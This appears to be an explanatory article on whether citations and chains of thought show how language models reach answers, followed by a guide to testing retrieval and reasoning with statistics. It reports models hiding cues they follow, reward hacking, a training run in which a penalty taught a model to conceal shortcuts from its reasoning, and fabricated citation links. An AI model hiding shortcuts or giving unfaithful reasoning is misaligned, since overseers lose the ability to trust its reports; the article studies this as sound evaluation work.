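Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the doctors' criteria. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. For 2,065 questions, the doctors had listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such claim. One example was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

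Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete. The correlation was 0.01, and 0.06 on short questions. Overviews with no citations scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness combined, and those with citations scored about the same, at 39.2%.

The result is weaker evidence against citations than it seems. Even on accuracy, 89% of the lost points were for missing content, which a check of the existing statements can't detect. HallOumi also disagreed with people on 19 of 100 statements, and errors like that make any real relation look weaker. The study shows that well-supported statements aren't a sign of a good medical answer overall, but a supported statement may still be more likely to be true than an unsupported one.

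### Citations added after the answer

A model may write a sentence from its parametric knowledge, and the system may then look for a page to cite that matches it. The result looks the same as when the model reads the page first, which is what readers naturally assume happened. The page may even support the sentence, but the model didn't use the page when writing it.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their results. They also suggest that the overviews may rely mainly on what Gemini learned in training, or that the web pages may be out of date or differ from medical consensus. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right. As they point out, that would require comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval.

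Another test is to change the documents and see whether the answer changes with them, as Lewis and colleagues did with questions about political office-holders. People outside Google can't do this with AI Overviews, because Google chooses the pages.

A good source is good evidence for a sentence even if the system found it after writing the sentence, so the order matters less if the reader only wants to know whether the sentence is true. It matters more if the reader takes the citation as a sign that the system surveyed the evidence, because a system that searches for a page to match a finished sentence will tend to find one that agrees, even if most pages on the subject don't.

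### Links, copies and missing conditions

Readers can check a claim against its source only if the link leads to that source. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a March 2025 test, gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for each excerpt returned the original article in the first three results. The AI tools often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined. They also made up links and cited copies of articles on other sites. The paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones, and licensing deals with publishers didn't guarantee accurate citations.

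Those tools included Grok-2 and other models that are now old. The six chatbots in the 2026 news study described earlier were mostly accurate, though they had to answer questions about the content of the news and didn't have to link to a particular article.

In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a more recent test, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots attributed claims to sources inconsistently. They sometimes presented outdated information as current, or rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. An official page can contain the same rule as such an answer, so a reader who only looks for matching words would miss the mistake.

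### The hint test

A written chain of thought raises a similar problem, because it may leave out what decided the answer. A chain is called faithful if it reflects what decided the answer. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether a chain is faithful, so researchers change something in the prompt and check whether the chain mentions it.

In the hint test, a model answers a question twice, first as written and then with a cue such as "An expert thinks the answer is B." Suppose it answers C the first time and B the second. The cue probably caused the change, but some answers change by chance, so the test needs many questions. If the second chain of thought supports B with facts from the question and never mentions the expert, it isn't faithful.

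Turpin and colleagues (2023) used such tests to show that models often follow a cue while writing what looks like independent reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on reasoning models, and Anthropic presented the work as *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), the models revealed their use of a hint in only 1–20% of cases.

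The percentage covers only cases where researchers had planted a hint and the model had used it, so it doesn't mean that at least 80% of ordinary chains are unfaithful. A hint also lets the model reach an answer without any reasoning, which makes the chain less necessary than it would be on a hard problem.

### Removing one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty tested newer models without planting hints. They removed one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. They also supplied each sentence alone to see whether it was enough to produce the same answer. The table shows some of the results on GSM8K, the school-level word problems:

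| Model | Removing one step changed the answer | One step alone gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| o4-mini | 87.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 92.5% | 6.7% |

The same happened with Claude on 486 medical questions, where removing a step changed the answer less than 2% of the time. In one case, the model listed a high count of one type of white blood cell among its reasons for a diagnosis. A doctor reading the chain would assume this finding mattered, but based on these results, the model would almost certainly have given the same diagnosis without it.

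Basu and Chakraborty call such steps decorative, which fairly describes their effect on the answer. But a strong model may not need every step on easy questions, just as Gemma could ignore most of the errors in its GSM8K chains. Although the test shows that the answer didn't depend on any one sentence, the model may still have needed the chain as a whole.

Their other conclusion, that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes chains faithful, is less certain. In a test where the only possible answers were "positive" and "negative", o4-mini gave its original answer just 1.6% of the time when given only one reasoning step, whereas guessing would match it about half the time. Most likely, o4-mini often gave no usable answer when its reasoning was incomplete, and the program counted this as a change. If so, the 87.5% in the table may be too high too.

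Prompting DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary led it to write about 18 steps instead of 12. But the share of steps whose removal changed the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

### Which steps change where the model is heading

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step contributes without deleting any. They stopped a finished chain after each step and had the model continue from there 50 times. The share of continuations that reach the original answer shows how settled the answer is at that point. The effect of a step is then:

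effect = share reaching the original answer after the step − share reaching it before the step

They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed this share by more than 10 points and the change lasted.

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The share didn't change the first time, but it rose from about 52% to 94% the second time, when the model found a wrong sign in the position of a point. The two sentences look equally important. Such steps are also rare, making up 1.8% of all steps in one set of mathematics chains.

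Du and colleagues then combined this measure with the hint test. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, 100 descriptions of personal conflicts in which online readers had strongly agreed that the writer was in the wrong. The cue suggested that the writer was not in the wrong. The model gave that answer in 37% of cases without the cue and 95% with it.

The share of responses with at least one consequential step was 58% without the cue but only 15% with it. In the other 85% of responses with the cue, no step made a clear difference, not even one that mentioned the cue, which suggests that the model had usually chosen its answer before it wrote anything. So even a chain that mentions the cue, and so passes the ordinary hint test, may be mostly a justification for an answer already chosen.

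The result comes from one small model and 100 examples, and 42% of the ordinary responses had no consequential step either. A necessary step can also have no measured effect. If a model would always work out the same part of a logic problem, writing that part down doesn't change which answer the chain is likely to reach, even though the answer may depend on it. The measure shows how settled the answer was, not whether the steps are valid.

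### Training that hides shortcuts

Training can make chains of thought less informative. During reinforcement learning, models sometimes engage in reward hacking, which means finding shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Many models mention the shortcut in their chain of thought, so an obvious idea is to penalize chains that do.

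Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google did this by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the chain | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
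| Share of shortcuts that the chain didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The penalty therefore taught the model to write less about shortcuts while still taking them. If the last two measures are comparable, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1).

In a similar run where the training process couldn't see the chain of thought, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the other model stop. Both results come from small experiments. Google didn't use the penalized run in any model it released, and cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

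Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in a chain. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro does better than any current model on CoTControl, a test of this ability. The test didn't exist when Google released the model, so nobody knew this at the time. If a model can control its chain, a chain that shows no problem is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, though having this ability doesn't mean that the model uses it to hide anything.

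### Why imperfect chains are still worth reading

An incomplete chain of thought can still expose a mistake. In the Google run, a reader could have found 88.8% of the shortcuts mentioned in the chain at the start, and 63.6% after the penalty had taken effect. Someone reading only the final answers would have had to test the solutions to find any of them.

Chains of thought also contain doubts that the answers leave out. Models in *AbstentionBench* noted in their reasoning that information was missing but didn't say so in their answers, and Gemini 3.5 Flash noted conflicts with documents but didn't mention them to the user.

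Du and colleagues found more direct evidence by training models to predict from the text alone which steps were consequential. They then checked the 0.5% of steps that each model rated highest. In chains that ended in a wrong answer, the stronger models were correct on 55–60% of those steps, close to the most that measurement noise allowed. In chains that ended in a right answer, they were correct on only 8–16%. So the text is a much better guide to what led to a wrong answer than to what led to a right one.

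Part of that difference may arise because, in wrong answers, the consequential step was often the one that stated the final answer. That step is easy to find but doesn't explain the mistake. Models without special training for the task did poorly on both kinds of chain.

Du and colleagues cite work by Emmons and colleagues (2025), among others, which found that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it. The tests with the lowest rates of faithfulness used hints or easy questions, where the model had another way to reach the answer. In a long calculation, by contrast, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them.

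### What a good citation or a good chain establishes

A citation is good evidence for a claim if the cited page is reliable and states the same thing about the same person, place and date. The citation doesn't show that other sources agree, that the answer is complete, or that the system used the page to write it. A claim that the cited page doesn't support may still be true, but the citation gives the reader no reason to believe it. In Xu and colleagues' audit, unsupported claims were 2.6 times as likely to be missing from the cited pages as to contradict them, so looking for a second source will often be more useful than assuming the claim is false.

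A chain of thought can establish more when the reader can check its steps. If the premises of a calculation or proof are right and every step is valid, the answer is right, even if the chain is unfaithful, meaning the model reached the answer some other way.

Omissions in the written reasoning matter for judgments, where the steps are reasons and not proofs. A model that recommends one job applicant over another can list only true facts and still leave out the detail that decided the choice, such as a hint in the prompt about whom the manager prefers. Running the same request several more times with the hint removed or the applicant's name changed might reveal the omission, but reading the reasoning more closely won't.

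A mistake in a chain of thought is a good reason to check the answer, but it doesn't prove the answer wrong, since the model may not have used the faulty step.

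## Testing whether either technique helps on your own questions

The same technique can help one model much more than another. In *ReasonLab* (2026), Preet, Lin and Patel found that turning on built-in reasoning for multiple-choice questions raised GPT-5.4's score by 12.7 points but Claude Sonnet 4's by only 2.1, on overlapping sets of questions. A team therefore has to measure the effect with its own model, documents and questions.

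### Collecting the questions

The best test questions are ones that users have asked. Each needs a reference answer and, where one exists, the passage that supports it, which will help locate failures later. Public question sets are a poor substitute because the model may have been trained on them. That would raise its score without retrieval, so the test would understate how much retrieval helps on private documents.

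Some of the test questions should have no answer in the documents. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial RAG products on 1,000 factual questions, with one document collected for each. Eighteen of the documents turned out not to contain the answer. Over three runs of those 18 questions, Google's product answered 53 times out of 54, OpenAI's 12 times and CustomGPT.ai's 9 times. Google's answers were right 33 times, presumably from parametric knowledge. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. Eighteen questions are too few to tell whether OpenAI's and CustomGPT.ai's rates really differ, so a team that cares whether its system declines to answer should include more.

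### Running four configurations

| | No written steps | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | Direct | Reasoning only |
| Retrieved documents | Retrieval only | Both |

All four are necessary because the gain from using both techniques may not equal the sum of their separate gains. If retrieval adds 6 points and reasoning adds 4, using both might add 10, or only 6. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) points out that researchers usually test each RAG technique alone against a simple baseline, so their results give no basis for predicting how a combination will perform. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025), a study of questions about state law, found that chain-of-thought with citations made little difference when added to retrieval.

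Everything else should stay the same, including the model, the length limit and the instruction about when to abstain. If only the retrieval configurations are told to decline when the documents lack the answer, the effect of that instruction will look like an effect of retrieval. Do Rosario and colleagues discovered from their logs, after the test, that only two of the three products had received such an instruction.

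The direct configuration also needs checking. Preet and colleagues found that GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions when they requested no reasoning, and this was visible only in the token counts. A model can also work through the problem in its visible answer. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 without a reasoning chain solved 46.3% of a set of competition problems when it could write freely, but none when it had to complete a phrase such as "Thus, the answer is".

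Each configuration should run at least three times. In the test of commercial products, 1–3% of outcomes changed between identical runs, which would be two to six answers in a set of 200. Repeats also show whether a model is right every time, which mattered in the Wharton report. For multiple-choice questions, changing the order of the options also helps. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer at least once on 54.7% of questions when the options were reordered.

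Running the same 200 questions three times doesn't give you 600 independent results, because a question that is hard in one run is usually hard in the next. One solution, which *DRBENCHER* (2026) uses, is to count each question once, with the result it had in most of its runs.

### Scoring the answers

Each answer is right, wrong or an abstention. Exact-match scoring may reject correct paraphrases more often in one configuration than another. The program that finds the final answer in a response can distort the scores even more. Preet and colleagues tested a technique that has the model write practice questions before answering. Scoring the first answer in the response instead of the last changed that technique's accuracy by more than 30 points and every other technique's by 0.2 points or less. A small trial run in which someone reads responses from all four configurations will catch many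 such faults. In their trial, do Rosario and colleagues found a broken abstention detector that would have scored every abstention as wrong.

Many teams use another language model to judge answers, and how well this works depends on the kind of answer. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) compared a model judge with fixed rules on retail questions with short, well-defined answers. The two differed by at most 0.8 points for any type of answer.

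Other judges were much less reliable. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge three models' answers to HotpotQA questions. The judge passed 32–43% of the wrong answers and failed 6–12% of the right ones, so the models' accuracy appeared to be 52–57% when it was actually 30–33%. (One table gives the true accuracy as 21%, but that doesn't fit these error rates and matches the search's success rate.) Some of the "wrong" answers were probably acceptable, because the reference labels required an exact match.

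*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found the opposite bias on legal questions, where the judge failed 15% of the answers that people considered right and passed only 3% of those they considered wrong. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a test of a policy assistant for students, GPT-5.4 was too generous. Its average score for correctness was 1.44 out of 2, while people's was 1.24. Its agreement with them was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

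A judge's errors affect the comparison as well as the scores. If a judge passes 94% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones, as GPT-4o-mini did for one model, a real gain of 4.5 points would appear as 4.5 × (0.94 − 0.32), or 2.8 points. A judge that is more lenient in one configuration can also show a gain where there is none. If 70% of answers were wrong in both configurations, and the judge passed 43% of the wrong ones in one and 32% in the other, the first would appear to be 7.7 points better.

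The judge should therefore see only the question, the reference answer and the final answer, without the reasoning or the name of the configuration. People should check a sample of answers from each configuration and every answer the judge counts as helped or harmed, even when several judges agree, since judges can share a bias. Adding more automatic labels doesn't remove the need for human ones. When von Däniken and colleagues added 5,000 judged answers to 200 that had reference labels, the 95% range for accuracy narrowed only from 12.5 points to 11.5.

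### Deciding whether a gain is more than chance

Suppose a team compares direct answering with retrieval only on 200 questions (the numbers are invented):

| | Right with retrieval | Not right with retrieval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without | 111 | 9 | 120 |
| Not right without | 18 | 62 | 80 |
| Total | 129 | 71 | 200 |

Retrieval helped on 18 questions and harmed 9, a gain of 4.5 points. McNemar's test estimates how easily chance could produce this. It looks only at the 27 questions whose result changed, because the other 173 don't favour either configuration. If retrieval made no difference overall, each changed question would be equally likely to be helped or harmed, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that 27 tosses split at least as unevenly as 18 to 9, in either direction:

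p = 2 × (number of ways to get 9 or fewer heads) / 2^27 = 2 × 8,192,524 / 134,217,728 ≈ 0.12

A useless technique would therefore produce a split this uneven in about one test in eight. That misses the usual standard of p below 0.05, so the gain could easily be luck. With 27 changes, the split would have to be at least 20 to 7 to meet that standard.

The test was too small to tell whether retrieval helps, since an approximate 95% range for the gain runs from −0.6 to 9.6 points. On 800 questions, the same proportions would give 72 helped and 36 harmed, and p would fall below 0.001.

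Hanna and Feng's results show the same calculation on real data. They asked four models to reason before answering 1,140 academic questions:

| Model | Helped | Harmed | Change in accuracy | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 115 | 32 | +7.3 | < 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 193 | 119 | +6.5 | < 0.001 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 | 72 | +2.3 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89 | 78 | +1.0 | 0.44 |

Reasoning changed 167 of Qwen's results for a net gain of 11, which is well within chance.

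Four configurations allow six pairwise comparisons, and each adds another chance of a lucky result. A team can choose the one or two comparisons that matter before running the test, or require a lower p-value. For six comparisons, Do Rosario and colleagues divided 0.05 by six and required p below 0.0083.

Abstentions need a separate count because models with similar accuracy can behave very differently. On Natural Questions with one search method, the three models von Däniken and colleagues tested were right 23.9%, 24.2% and 24.3% of the time. But in 16.4%, 41.4% and 49.6% of cases, respectively, they either answered correctly from complete evidence or abstained when evidence was missing.

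### Finding the stage that failed

The system's records can narrow down the cause of each failure. You can check, in order, whether the answer survived the splitting of the documents, appeared in the search results, and reached the finished prompt. In Muthyam's pipeline, which threw away very short fragments, 23 of the 500 questions lost their answer before any search when passages were 80 tokens long, compared with three at 140 tokens. Looking for the supporting passage itself is safer than looking for the words of the answer.

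If the records don't settle the question, the team can change one thing at a time and see what repairs the answer:

| Change | Likely fault if the answer becomes right |
|---|---|
| Put a passage known to contain the answer in place of the lowest-ranked one | Splitting, search or packing |
| Keep that passage and remove all the others | Distraction by the other passages |
| Keep the original prompt and supply a correct first step | The start of the model's reasoning |

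The order of the first two changes matters because replacing all the passages with the right one would add evidence and remove distractors at once, and the team couldn't tell which had fixed the answer. If the right passage was already in the prompt, the team can start by removing the others. If none of the changes fixes the answer, the model may be unable to use the evidence, or the reference answer may be wrong.

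Supplying a first step is the least conclusive of these tests because the step may give away part of the answer. If the model then answers correctly, you know that it could finish from there, but not why it started badly.

Some wrong answers also become right when you just rerun the model. *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025) therefore reran failed questions with nothing added and subtracted the number this fixed from the number fixed after each change. If inserting the right passage fixes 12 of 20 failures and a plain rerun fixes 3, the passage accounts for about 9.

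### Putting a price on wrong answers

Accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the best strategy, with or without retrieval, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). An alternative is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −k for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − k(1 − p), which is positive only when p > k / (k + 1). With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence, and with a penalty of 4, above 80%.

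In the example with 200 questions, suppose retrieval also makes the model abstain less often:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, k = 0 | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval | 120 | 20 | 60 | 120 | 100 | 40 |
| With retrieval | 129 | 26 | 45 | 129 | 103 | 25 |

Retrieval adds nine right answers and six wrong ones, so it helps overall only if a wrong answer does less harm than 1.5 right answers (9/6) do good. A team choosing a film might accept that trade-off, but a pharmacy probably wouldn't. Whoever runs the test should set the penalty for a wrong answer before anyone sees the results, so that nobody can pick a value that favours the system they prefer.

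The ranking of the three commercial products also changed with the penalty:

| Product | Accuracy | Score, k = 4 | Score, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.968 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI | 0.948 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 0.866 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

Google's product had the highest accuracy but came last at the highest penalty, 9. It fell partly because a second rule marked any answer as wrong, even a true one, on the 18 questions the documents didn't cover. Without that rule, Google's product would score about 0.70 at that penalty, ahead of CustomGPT.ai's at 0.67 but behind OpenAI's. The rule makes sense for a system that must answer only from its documents, but not for one whose users just want the right answer.
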